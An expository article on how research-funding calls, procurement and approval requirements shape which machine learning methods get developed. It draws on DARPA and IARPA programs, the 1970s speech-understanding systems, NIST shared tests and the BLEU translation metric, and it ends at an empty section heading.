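# How funder and procurement requirements steer which machine learning methods get developed

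## How a funder's or regulator's rule reaches the choice of method

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Governments pay for research in the field, buy its products, and decide whether a system containing a trained model may fly in an aircraft or read scans in a hospital. In each role, a government sets conditions before it pays or approves, such as a target score, a design feature or a record of tests. Here, "requirement" means any such condition, whether a funder, a buyer or a regulator sets it. Developers tend to work on whatever will win the grant, contract or approval, so a requirement can draw years of effort to one technique and leave another unfunded.

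A machine learning method is a way of turning data into a model. It fixes the form of the model (a tree of yes-or-no questions, say, or a neural network, which is a large web of simple numerical units) and the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples. Several methods usually compete for the same task because each has different strengths. In 2022, for example, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, opened a program on working out who wrote an anonymous text. Its call for proposals, *Human Interpretable Attribution of Text using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) Program* (2022), compared the available options. Human experts could do the task but were slow. Older statistical methods such as logistic regression exposed more of their rationale, but they needed long writing samples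 and could use only the kinds of stylistic clue that people had chosen beforehand. Neural language models were the state of the art but were far too complex for anyone to audit. No option was best in every respect, so the choice depended on which strengths mattered most to the funder.

### The anatomy of a research program

IARPA follows the model of the older Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. The National Academies' *Government/Industry/Academic Relationships for Technology Development* (2005) noted that DARPA has no laboratories or test facilities of its own. It therefore influences technology almost entirely through the work it pays others to do and the terms it sets.

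A DARPA program starts with a program manager, who is a specialist in the field. According to DARPA's *Program Managers*, these managers define the challenges and milestones and typically serve less than five years. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* describes a flat organization that gives them autonomy and tolerates failure. One person's view of a field can thus shape several years of its funding. However, a former manager recalls in *The DARPA Model*, a book about the agency, that office directors coached managers on their proposed programs and the agency's director made the final decision.

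The agency then publishes a call for proposals, usually a "broad agency announcement". DARPA's guide to these announcements (2023) allows them only for research that advances the state of the art, and only when the agency can expect good proposals with varying technical approaches. A call for a specific program generally sets out goals, metrics and thresholds. Reviewers judge scientific and technical merit, relevance to DARPA's mission and whether the costs are realistic, plus any criteria the manager adds. The manager may not substitute his or her own ideas for an applicant's. Applicants therefore formally choose the method, but the manager chooses the metrics, which can limit the methods applicants can propose even if the call doesn't name any.

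IARPA planned HIATUS for 42 months in three phases, and each research team had to build software that attributes texts to authors and software that rewrites a text to hide its author. The targets rose with each phase. For texts of more than 700 words, attribution software in the first phase had to recognize 85 percent of an author's documents while wrongly accepting no more than 10 percent of other people's. The limit on wrong acceptances fell to 5 percent in the second phase. In the third, the software had to recognize 90 percent with a limit of 1 percent, and also handle snippets of 20 to 30 words. IARPA scored the rewriting software by how much it degraded the performance of rival teams' attribution software, so progress on one side made the other side's task harder.

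A separate test group, rather than the teams themselves, scores the submitted software on held-out data, which developers cannot see before the scoring. IARPA's *HIATUS* lists the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories as part of this group. The call added two safeguards. When the testers later release part of the data so that teams can study their errors, they remove every author who appears in it from the data still held back. At the end of each of the first two phases, they also pool the data that the teams collected, so that later gains reflect a better technique rather than a bigger private collection.

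After each phase, the funder decides whether to continue. IARPA committed only to the first phase and kept the later ones as options, which it could exercise at its sole discretion based on performance, funding and priorities. A guest on the *Disbelief to Doubt* episode of IARPA's podcast described a result that misses its target but still improves on earlier work by perhaps a factor of ten. The agency gladly takes the result, but because the program has missed its metrics, "we move on". Success does not guarantee more money either. The National Academies found that a DARPA program generally stops at its planned end, and that any follow-up is a new decision that gives no weight to past investment. A method that needs ten years to mature therefore has to win funding decisions like these more than once.

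### Purchasing and approval

Public purchasing begins with a need for a working product. An agency describes what it wants, invites offers, compares them under published criteria and signs a contract, which may also cover matters such as data rights, updates and access for testers. DARPA separates this from research, so an office that needs supplies, services or a specific system must use a different kind of solicitation, such as a request for proposals. This affects methods because a purchaser mostly chooses among techniques that already work, while a research funder can pay for one that does not exist yet. Some newer arrangements fall between purchasing and research funding. *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition* (Host, 2026) describes a standing venue, with a special focus on cybersecurity and AI security, that takes submissions from companies until July 2027. Agencies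 can browse responses that the government has already vetted and move towards a contract without starting again. One submission can lead to awards from several agencies, so the vetting standard matters more to a company than the terms of any single purchase.

Pre-market approval laws forbid companies to sell or operate certain products until a regulator has accepted evidence that they are safe enough. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration reviews this evidence for higher-risk medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. These laws apply even to companies that receive no public money. The maker pays for the evidence, and a refusal keeps the product out of the whole market, whereas a company that loses a bid loses only one contract. If nobody knows how to produce the accepted kind of evidence for a method, that method cannot be used commercially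 in the regulated product, however accurate it is.

### What a requirement can ask for

A performance requirement, such as "find 90 percent of the tumors in these scans", specifies a result and leaves the method open. A method requirement, such as "use a decision tree with at most 20 branches", specifies the technique or design. An evidence requirement, such as "submit a clinical trial" or "submit a proof that the dose never exceeds this limit", specifies what the developer must show. The categories overlap in practice. If only one technique can produce the required proof, the evidence requirement is in effect a method requirement.

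A single program can set requirements for performance, evidence and method. In February 2026 DARPA opened a call on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that draws conclusions from explicit logical rules. Grosof (2026) presented the metrics to applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*. The system's error rate must be no higher than that of the best existing system. Its answers must come with automatic proofs that a person can follow. Its design must combine at least one learning component with at least one reasoning component, and the second phase requires at least one more learning component.

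CLARA's method requirement is meant to improve on the usual industrial design, which attaches reasoning tools to a large language model from the outside. DARPA's *CLARA* program page calls the resulting assurance weak. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) allows language models as a kind of neural network, but requires the reasoning to sit "in the guts" of the learning. DARPA wants to move away from models that merely send requests to an external reasoning program. Method requirements can also rule approaches out. HIATUS, otherwise fairly open, excluded any approach that relied exclusively on stylistic features chosen in advance by people.

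### Properties that bear on alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. An alignment-relevant property is one that affects whether they do. Honesty is one such property. An honest chatbot that does not know a drug dose says so instead of inventing a number. Interpretability means people can find out why a system produced its output, as when a loan officer traces a refusal to two entries on the form. A robust road-sign reader still recognizes a stop sign with stickers on it. Provable limits on behavior are mathematical guarantees, for instance that an autopilot will never command a descent below a set altitude. Openness to correction means the people in charge can stop or change a system and it does not work around them.

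An ordinary accuracy score measures none of these directly. Whether they affect the choice of method depends on the form of the requirement. In an invented example, method A scores 90 on some task but has no proof of safe limits, while method B scores 85 and has one.

| Rule | Method A | Method B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 90 | 85 | A |
| Minimum score of 88 | passes | fails | A |
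| Bonus of more than 5 points for a proof | 90 | more than 90 | B |
| Proof mandatory | fails | passes | B |

Under the first two rules, B's proof earns no credit and may even hurt its chances. Suppose B's developers could raise their score to 91 by giving up whatever makes the proof possible. If only the score counts, they should do so, because they would then win, but the one method that had the property would lose it. A bonus of *b* points makes a proof worth having if it lowers the score by less than *b* points. Here the proof lowers B's score by 6 points. With a bonus of 5.5, B would beat A with its proof intact, but its developers would still do better without the proof. They would keep it only for a bonus above 6. Funders do not always state the size of the bonus. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for an earlier DARPA program, listed how the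 agency would measure explanations and marked the ability to identify and correct a system's errors as "extra credit", without giving a figure.

Requiring a proof decides between the methods immediately, but it can select a poor one. If B were the only method with a proof, it would win even with a score of 40, unless the rule also set a minimum. The CLARA call requires both proofs and an error rate no worse than that of the best existing system. If A were that system, A would fail for lack of a proof and B would fail by five points. A hospital buying under such a rule would have no method to buy. For a research funder, that outcome is acceptable and even desirable, because the money is meant for developing a third method that scores 90 and has the proof.

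### Two questions for every case

A method that succeeds after a funder favors it might have succeeded anyway. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) credits DARPA with the bulk of US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s, and describes the agency's shift towards applied work as "both reflecting and motivating changes" in the field. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) also found influence in both directions. They collected 7,187 documents from US defense funding calls issued between 2007 and 2023, and read a selection closely. The calls drew researchers towards military aims, while the technologies laboratories already offered shaped the military's priorities. The study covers what the agencies asked for but not what the money produced, so it cannot show how much any one call contributed to a method's success.

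Comparisons give better evidence of a rule's influence. If the method was already gaining ground before the rule, or advanced just as fast where no such rule applied, the rule probably did little. The case for influence is stronger where the favored work had no other source of money, which is less common now that private companies far outspend public funders on AI. A method's survival proves little by itself, because rules can also keep a method in use after better ones exist (lock-in).

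The second question is whether developers gained the property or only the score. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The popular version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. HIATUS shows how this could happen. Explanations that people can understand were a central goal, but the call set no numerical target for them and left the teams and testers to design the test. One suggestion was to give people only the explanations, have them re-rank the candidate documents, and measure their accuracy. A team could do well on that test with an opaque network that picks the author and a separate program that lists plausible clues of style. People would rank the documents correctly and still not know why the network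 had chosen that author.

Applicants to CLARA raised the same worry, that teams would tune their systems to the program's hackathons, joint exercises in which teams solve scenarios written by the evaluators. DARPA replied that the hackathons count for only part of one of six metrics, and that most of the others apply to tasks the teams choose for themselves. This reduces the risk of tuning, but it lets a team pick an easy task. The evaluators do check the results and help choose the systems for comparison. A developer who has to supply a proof can likewise prove a limit that hardly matters, or prove it only for a simplified model of the aircraft. To find out whether a system has the required property or only scores well, someone has to examine it in a way its developers did not prepare for, with fresh data, a deliberate attack or a record of use in the field.

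## A speech program with numerical targets, 1966 to 1976

In the early 1960s the US Defense Department, National Science Foundation and Central Intelligence Agency were funding research on machine translation and wanted advice on whether to continue. The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to advise them. The committee judged the field mainly on its practical use, because the agencies had mostly hoped for cheaper or better translations. In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC reported that people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations and scored 29 percent lower on comprehension. With editors correcting the output, the Air Force's system cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for outside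 human translators. The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

Hutchins (1996) writes in *ALPAC* that this verdict ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years, but he warns against exaggerating its effect. The projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard had ended by 1964, and Georgetown's had received no money after 1963. Wayne State University carried on until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975. When Nelson (1967) covered the findings for *Science*, only a few American institutions still had projects. The verdict therefore seems to have deepened a decline that had already begun. The committee had not meant to stop research on language altogether. Pierce separately asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and wanted funders to judge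 it as science.

In 1969 Pierce attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarizes his argument that listeners catch only part of what other people say and guess the rest from what they know. On a noisy train, a native speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. A general speech recognizer would therefore need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. Pierce also complained that researchers were collecting experiences instead of running experiments. Bell Labs, Pierce's employer, stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it only several years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

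Despite the letter, DARPA, then called ARPA, began its Speech Understanding Research program in 1971. The National Research Council records that Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, went ahead against the advice of a committee that Pierce chaired.

### The 1971 targets

Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. A study group that included Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University and the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to follow it with five more. Raj Reddy, who helped to build several of the resulting systems at Carnegie Mellon, later described the group's targets. According to Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, a successful system had to

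- accept connected speech, in which words run together without pauses, from many speakers
- handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a grammar written for one constrained task
- make semantic errors in fewer than 10 percent of cases
- use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech
- work within five years.

A semantic error is a mistake about what the speaker wants. A system that transcribes "the article" as "an article" but still fetches the right document has not made a semantic error.

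This performance requirement did not specify how strict the grammar could be, although a stricter grammar makes the task far easier. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible five-word sentences if any word can follow any other, but only about 1.4 million if the grammar permits 17 words at each point.

### How the systems worked

Reddy estimated that a designer faced 10 to 15 major decisions with several options each, which allowed between a million and a hundred million possible systems. His group therefore built a series of throwaway systems instead of perfecting one design. It demonstrated the first, Hearsay-I, in 1972, followed by Dragon in 1974 and Harpy and Hearsay-II in 1976.

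Hearsay-II combined many weak clues to interpret speech. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot tell "till" from "tell" or "rings" from "brings". With the name Bob in between, the listener has four possible phrases and may not be able to choose among them by sound alone. Hearsay-II divided the work among separate programs called knowledge sources, each of which handled one kind of evidence and wrote its guesses to a shared database called the blackboard.

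1. One program cuts the recording into short segments and compares each with 98 stored sound patterns.
2. Other programs propose types of syllable that fit the segments, then words that contain those syllables. At each syllable, about 50 of the 1,011 words in the vocabulary usually survive.
3. Further programs join neighboring words into phrases and check them against the grammar.
4. For a promising phrase, one program predicts which words could come immediately before or after it. Another compares those predictions with the sound.
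5. When a complete sentence scores highly enough, or the computing allowance runs out, the system stops and turns its best guess into a database query.

The order of these steps varies. Any change on the blackboard triggers the programs that can use it, a rating program scores each new guess, and a scheduler runs the most promising action next. The system can thus start from a clearly heard word in the middle of a sentence and work outwards in both directions. Researchers could also add or remove a knowledge source to see what difference it made.

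Dragon, which James Baker developed, put all its knowledge into one network. Every path through the network represented a permitted pronunciation of a permitted sentence. Baker treated speech as a Markov process, in which the speaker moves through a series of hidden states and the chance of each move depends only on the current state. Each state also makes some sounds more likely than others. In standard notation, the score of the best path that reaches state *j* at time *t* is

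*V<sub>t</sub>*(*j*) = *b<sub>j</sub>*(*o<sub>t</sub>*) × max<sub>*i*</sub> [*V<sub>t−1</sub>*(*i*) × *a<sub>ij</sub>*]

Here *a<sub>ij</sub>* is the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j*, and *b<sub>j</sub>*(*o<sub>t</sub>*) is the probability that state *j* produces the sound measured at time *t*. Suppose two paths reach the same state with scores of 0.02 and 0.01. Whatever comes next will multiply both scores by the same amount, so the system can discard the weaker path. This method, called dynamic programming, finds the best path through the network without listing every path. But Dragon still had to evaluate every state as it worked through the recording, including those in very unlikely sentences, so the amount of computation grew in proportion to the size of the network.

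Harpy, by Bruce Lowerre and Reddy, kept the single network but dropped the probabilities of moving between states. The developers compiled the network in advance from the grammar, the pronunciations and the ways sounds change where words meet. To recognize speech, Harpy used beam search, which kept the best path so far and the near misses at each segment of speech and discarded the rest. If the best path scored 90, it might keep one at 80 and discard one at 40. Harpy could discard the correct sentence if its opening scored badly, so it couldn't guarantee the best answer as Dragon could. But it avoided most of Dragon's computation and never had to go back and try another path.

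### What the scores compare

Reddy's figures come from different tests, so only some of them are comparable. The table gives computation in millions of instructions per second of speech, and the target was about 300.

| System | Test | Errors | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-I | Range of tasks, 162 utterances | 69% of sentences, 45% of words | 3 to 15 |
| Hearsay-I | Chess, after careful training | 21% of sentences, 7% of words | 2 |
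| Dragon | Range of tasks | 51% of sentences | 14 to 50 |
| Harpy | 1,011 words, simple grammar | 3% of words, 5% semantic | About a tenth of the target |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 words, same grammar as Harpy | 16% of sentences, 16% semantic | 2 to 20 times Harpy's |
| Hearsay-II | 1,011 words, more complex grammar | 42% of sentences, 26% semantic | 2 to 20 times Harpy's |

Harpy's error rate was well below the target. Reddy's introduction credits Hearsay-II with similar accuracy, but Hearsay-II made three times as many semantic errors on the same grammar. Its test also used about 100 utterances from the training data, which normally makes a system look more accurate than it is. Erman and colleagues later reported that Hearsay-II interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly, a better result that was right at the edge of the target. If Harpy needed roughly 30 million instructions per second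 of speech, Hearsay-II needed between 60 million and 600 million, so its slowest runs would have exceeded the computing limit.

Harpy's accuracy depended on sound patterns tuned to each speaker. In a separate test on strings of spoken digits, it got 2 percent of words wrong with these patterns and 7 percent wrong with general patterns across 20 speakers. Over the telephone, the error rate reached as much as 11 percent.

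### What the targets did not score

A restricted grammar suited Harpy because its developers had to build every permitted sentence into the network beforehand. The target required only one constrained task, so this was no disadvantage. If a user had phrased a request outside the grammar, Harpy could at best have matched it to a different, permitted sentence. The target did not measure how systems handled such requests.

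Hearsay-II's designers wanted a system that could respond sensibly when a speaker strayed from the expected language or when it recognized only part of a sentence. There is some evidence that it could. On the harder grammar, it got 42 percent of the sentences wrong but only 26 percent of the meanings, so it often got the meaning of a request right without transcribing it correctly. The designers also wanted a general way of solving problems with many uncertain sources of evidence. Other groups soon applied the blackboard design to image understanding and protein crystallography, and the National Research Council calls it a significant advance in AI.

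Harpy's design also had practical drawbacks. Reddy acknowledged that it needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words or to more complex grammars. Roberts had originally wanted a 10,000-word system, so the smaller target favored a design that might have struggled with the larger one. Reddy thought the obstacle could be overcome. His group was already running a version that kept the network in secondary storage, and it was about as fast and accurate as Harpy on the 1,011-word task. Hearsay-II, with a semantic error rate of 26 percent, was far from useful, and Reddy thought that judging its full potential would take many more years. Its designers had a reasonable research aim, but they had not shown that it would do better than Harpy on unrestricted speech. A second test with sentences from outside the grammar would have compared the two designs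 more fairly.

The program's effect on statistical methods was mixed. Baker's approach was far from the mainstream at Carnegie Mellon, where most researchers tried to give computers explicit knowledge about language. If experts had written a method requirement, it might well have excluded his approach. The open target let his system, Dragon, compete, and its results led Lowerre and Reddy to study why it had done so well. Harpy then won with a network and pruning but without Dragon's Markov model, so the scoring favored those two techniques and not probabilities in particular.

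IBM also worked on statistical speech recognition. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, dates the start of ARPA's program to 1971, in parallel with work by a task force at IBM. James Baker and his wife Janet, who had worked on the approach with him, joined IBM after finishing their doctorates in 1975, so the method could continue when ARPA's money ended. Carnegie Mellon had still been important to the method's development, because the Bakers' previous university had neither speech experts nor enough computing power for the work.

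### The end of the program

Harpy met the published specifications in September 1976, but ARPA did not fund the second five years. The National Research Council attributes part of the trouble to testing, because the agency and its contractors had not worked out the details at the start and disagreed about how to interpret the results. Some of ARPA's own managers believed the program had failed. One major system, a joint effort by SRI and the System Development Corporation, was never tested.

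Licklider gave a different explanation, that the program had met its main objectives but had not produced "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". The numerical targets described a laboratory result, but the people deciding on further funding apparently wanted something closer to a product. Other observers concluded that short-term milestones can harm a young field. The case only partly supports that view, because work toward the milestones also produced Harpy. The clearer failure was that meeting the milestones did not settle whether the work deserved more support.

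Accounts differ on how long the program lasted. The linguist Mark Liberman says it was cut short after about three years, but Reddy describes a five-year effort that finished on time and within budget. The Council's dates match Reddy's account. Roberts had a ten-year plan in mind, but ARPA ended it after the first five years.

Other US agencies continued to fund speech technology after ARPA withdrew. At a symposium in December 1977, recorded in NASA's *Voice Technology for Interactive Real-Time Command/Control Systems Application* (1977), the Navy's Mike Curran counted more than a dozen government agencies that supported voice technology. He said that total government and industry funding was rising but moving from basic research towards engineering for particular uses. ARPA's withdrawal therefore did the most damage to the kind of long-term work that Hearsay-II's designers still needed.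 ARPA did not return to speech on a large scale until the mid-1980s, under the program manager Charles Wayne. This time, managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance.

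## Shared tests and the turn to statistical methods, 1985 to 2010

When Charles Wayne restarted DARPA's speech and language research in the mid-1980s, officials still remembered John Pierce's complaint about the field's "glamour and deceit", meaning impressive demonstrations with little evidence of progress. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) calls Wayne's solution "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Several teams worked on the same task with the same data, and a neutral party scored their systems on unseen material. Researchers now call this the common task method.

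The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, was the neutral party, and David Pallett ran its speech tests. NIST applied rules fixed in advance, which made disputes like the one that followed Harpy's results less likely.

*A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) says that no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time. Church helped bring statistics back into the field, so this is a participant's judgment. The claim is most plausible for long-term research, since other agencies had kept paying for voice engineering.

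### One round of testing

The linguist Mark Liberman describes the routine in a talk, *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015). In a typical round:

1. DARPA, NIST and the research teams agree on a task, such as transcribing spoken sentences, and NIST publishes a detailed plan for the evaluation.
2. NIST releases data for training and practice, along with the scoring software, and keeps the test data back.
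3. The teams build their systems and score them on the practice data as often as they like.
4. On a set date, the teams receive the test recordings without the transcripts. They run their systems and return the output.
5. NIST scores every entry in the same way and publishes the results, and the teams meet to explain their methods.
6. The old test data becomes practice material, and the next round uses new data and often a harder task.

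For speech, the usual score is the word error rate. The software lines up a system's output with a human transcript and counts the substituted words (*S*), the missing words (*D*, for deletions) and the extra words (*I*, for insertions). It then divides the total by *N*, the number of words in the transcript:

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*

Suppose the speaker says "show all ships in port" and the system writes "show tall ships port now". The output has one wrong word, one missing word and one extra word. That makes three errors for five spoken words, an error rate of 60 percent. No expert has to judge whether the system understood the request. The plan set a very pure performance requirement, because it specified the data and the score but left the technique to the teams.

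Many researchers disliked the testing routine at first. Liberman recalls complaints that it was like going back to first grade, with constant tests on prescribed work. But because the scoring software was public and automatic, teams that had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. They could try a change, see whether it improved the score, and decide the same day whether to keep it.

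### Why the tests rewarded statistics

In Liberman's account, the tests favored statistical methods even though the rules did not mention them. Speech and text are full of ambiguous evidence. A recognizer cannot tell "their" from "there" by sound, and the scoring software counts one error for a wrong choice, however good the reasoning behind it. If "their" is correct in 70 percent of similar contexts, a system that always chooses it makes 30 errors in 100 cases, and one that chooses at random makes about 50. Doing well on the test is therefore like gambling, in that it depends on knowing the odds.

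Developers of statistical systems need very large data sets to estimate probabilities. For example, IBM's translation system Candide predicted each English word from the two before it. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports about 75 million distinct three-word sequences in the system's English training text. Some 54 million of them occurred only once, which is too few for a reliable estimate. More text would always help, but it was expensive to collect and transcribe, so laboratories gained by sharing it. Shared data also made it easier to compare results and copy methods, which drew in more groups.

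The Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes collections of language data, opened in 1992, and a European counterpart followed in 1995. According to Liberman, taking part in shared tests became so valuable that many groups joined without funding. NIST's Text REtrieval Conference, which tests systems that search document collections, grew from 25 groups in 1992 to 93 in 2003.

Liberman also compares a 1983 meeting on applied language processing, where none of the 34 presentations used a published data set, with the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, where essentially all of the 274 did. The comparison is rough because the meetings had different purposes, but the difference is too large for that to explain it. The standard for judging work had also changed. Church and Hestness recall that reviewers used to give high grades to papers from their own school of thought and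 low grades to others. Few papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did a decade later.

### Three translation systems, 1992 to 1994

Machine translation was harder to evaluate because a sentence has many acceptable translations and no automatic scoring method existed. Around 1991, DARPA began a translation program with three projects that differed in almost every respect.

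| System | Developer | Translated into English from | Approach | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | IBM | French | Statistical | Fully automatic |
| Pangloss | Three universities | Spanish | Grammars and stored knowledge of meaning | Asks the user to resolve ambiguities |
| Lingstat | Dragon Systems | Japanese | Mixed | Helps the user write a translation |

Candide's developers imagined that every French sentence *f* had started as an English sentence *e*, which a noisy channel had garbled into French. The system searched for the English sentence most likely to have been the original:

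*ê* = argmax<sub>*e*</sub> Pr(*f* | *e*) × Pr(*e*)

Here argmax means the *e* that makes the product largest. The translation model, Pr(*f* | *e*), measures how well the French matches the meaning of the English. The language model, Pr(*e*), measures how likely the English sentence is on its own. A clumsy word-for-word rendering scores well on the translation model but badly on the language model, while a fluent sentence about something else scores well only on the language model.

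IBM trained the translation model on 2.2 million pairs of sentences, mostly from the records of the Canadian Parliament. The program began by treating every French word as an equally likely translation of every English word. If "chien" kept appearing in the translations of sentences that contained "dog", the program raised the probability that "dog" translates as "chien" and made "dog" a less likely source for the other French words in those sentences. It repeated this over the whole collection until the probabilities settled. Later versions of the model allowed for words that move, disappear or turn into several words, as when "not" becomes "ne ... pas".

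In *The DARPA Methodology* (1992), George Doddington of DARPA explained that the agency had built the entire program around objective evaluation, partly because such evaluation appeared to have succeeded in speech. He wanted "revolutionary" technology and wasn't trying to find out which product would help a translation office most.

The first full test took place in July 1992. To compare systems that handled different languages, the testers had professionals translate *Wall Street Journal* articles into French, Spanish and Japanese. The systems translated them back into English, and readers answered multiple-choice questions about the results. In *The DARPA Methodology*, White (1992) reported that even readers of the original articles made 13 errors, about one per passage. Panels of professional translators also graded the output as though a person had produced it.

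Neither method lasted in that form. The testers could not tell whether a poor result came from the system or from the professional translation into the foreign language. Expert panels were hard to assemble and slow to agree. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) describes a trial in which people who spoke only English judged the same output. Their ratings separated the systems more clearly. They took 11 minutes to rate a passage for accuracy and four to rate it for fluency, while the panels took 26 minutes per passage.

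From 1993 the program therefore used three measures. For fluency, evaluators rated how well each sentence read as English, from one to five, without seeing a correct version. For adequacy, they compared the machine's version with fragments of an expert translation and rated how much of each fragment's meaning it contained. The testers chose the fragments to avoid favoring either linguistic or statistical systems. For comprehension, evaluators answered questions about the text. All scores ran from 0 to 1.

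The table shows the fully automatic French results from *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) and *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994). Systran and XLT were commercial systems.

| Measure | Candide, 1993 | Systran, 1993 | Candide, January 1994 | XLT, January 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 0.580 | 0.540 | 0.524 | 0.554 |
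| Adequacy | 0.670 | 0.743 | 0.638 | 0.786 |
| Comprehension | 0.729 | 0.813 | 0.781 | 0.851 |

Candide probably improved between the 1993 and 1994 tests, although its reported fluency and adequacy scores fell. The testers had changed the scale, so a rating of three out of five counted as 0.6 in 1993 and 0.5 in 1994. On the 1994 scale, Candide's 1993 scores would have been roughly 0.48 for fluency and 0.59 for adequacy. The texts and evaluators also differed between the two tests, which makes the comparison less certain.

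Candide scored higher than Systran only in fluency, and XLT scored higher than Candide on every measure, so these results did not show that statistical methods had beaten rule-based ones. Candide's translations were in comparatively smooth English but lost more of the meaning, perhaps because its language model favored sentences that sounded right. Still, after about five years of work, Candide came impressively close to established products.

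Pangloss did much worse. Its adequacy score in January 1994 was 0.377, compared with 0.719 for Spanam, a Spanish translation system that the Pan American Health Organization used every day. Lingstat came first among the Japanese systems for comprehension and last for fluency and adequacy, so the choice of measure could reverse a ranking. Because the three research systems translated from different languages, their scores cannot show which approach was best.

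In August 1994 the program also dropped human-assisted output from the tests, which favored fully automatic systems. In the early rounds, testers had timed people translating with and without the software. By 1993 users of Lingstat needed 40 percent of the time that manual translation took, and users of Candide's editing tool needed 63 percent. Pangloss had slowed its users down in 1992, but a year later they needed 69 percent of the manual time.

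The testers argued that such results depended too much on the user's skill and the design of the screen. Doddington had already argued that the translation algorithm was the riskiest part of the technology, and that its quality would predict how much it helped a human translator. These were reasonable grounds for a research program. But Candide was the only one of the three systems designed to run without a user, and the change removed from the score what the other two were supposed to do well.

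The projects also borrowed from one another. In *Session 4*, an introduction to that year's papers, Hovy (1994) describes how Pangloss added several translation engines, one of which simply replaced words and phrases. Candide gained rules about grammar and word forms. For example, it reduced verbs to their infinitives so that it no longer had to learn "speak" and "speaks" separately. Repeated tests thus encouraged developers to adopt whatever worked, including methods from the rival approach.

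### An automatic score for translation

In the January 1994 round of DARPA's translation tests, 30 evaluators made an average of 769 judgments each in a day. A team could not repeat that after every change to its software, so translation researchers lacked the hourly feedback that had helped speech research. In July 2001, at a meeting of a later DARPA language program, IBM presented an automatic method for scoring translations. *BLEU* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) describes the method, and Doddington developed a variant for NIST.

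BLEU compares a system's output with one or more human translations. It calculates the share of the output's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in a human version. A repeated word earns credit only as many times as it appears there. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub> are the four shares,

BLEU = *B* × (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub> × *p*<sub>4</sub>)<sup>1/4</sup>

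The factor *B* penalizes output that is shorter than the human version. If the human version has length *r* and the output has length *c*, *B* equals *e*<sup>1 − *r*/*c*</sup> when *c* is less than *r*, and 1 otherwise.

If the human translation is "the committee approved the budget on Monday" and a system leaves out "on", all six words in its output match, as do four of its five pairs, three of its four triples and two of its three four-word sequences. The product is 1 × 4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4, and its fourth root is 0.795. The output is one word short, so *B* is *e*<sup>1 − 7/6</sup>, or 0.846, and the final score is 0.795 × 0.846 = 0.67.

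| Output | BLEU |
|---|---|
| the committee approved the budget Monday | 0.67 |
| the committee approved the budget on Tuesday | 0.81 |
| on Monday the panel passed the budget | 0 |

The version with the wrong day gets the highest score, while a correct paraphrase gets zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the human translation. Such extremes are rare in practice because developers pool the counts over hundreds of sentences and often use several human translations. But the scores still favor wording that matches those translations, which matters most when the systems being compared choose their words differently.

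*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gave two examples of BLEU disagreeing with human judges. In NIST's 2005 Arabic test, the judges ranked first an entry that people had edited, but it came only sixth on BLEU. In a separate comparison, judges rated Systran's rule-based output much better than its BLEU score implied. Statistical systems learned common word sequences from collections of human translations, and from 2003 developers could tune them to BLEU directly. Writers of grammar rules had no comparable way to raise the score. BLEU could still help a team compare two versions of its own statistical system, but it was biased as a test of which approach translated best.

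### Metrics, neural networks and a narrower field

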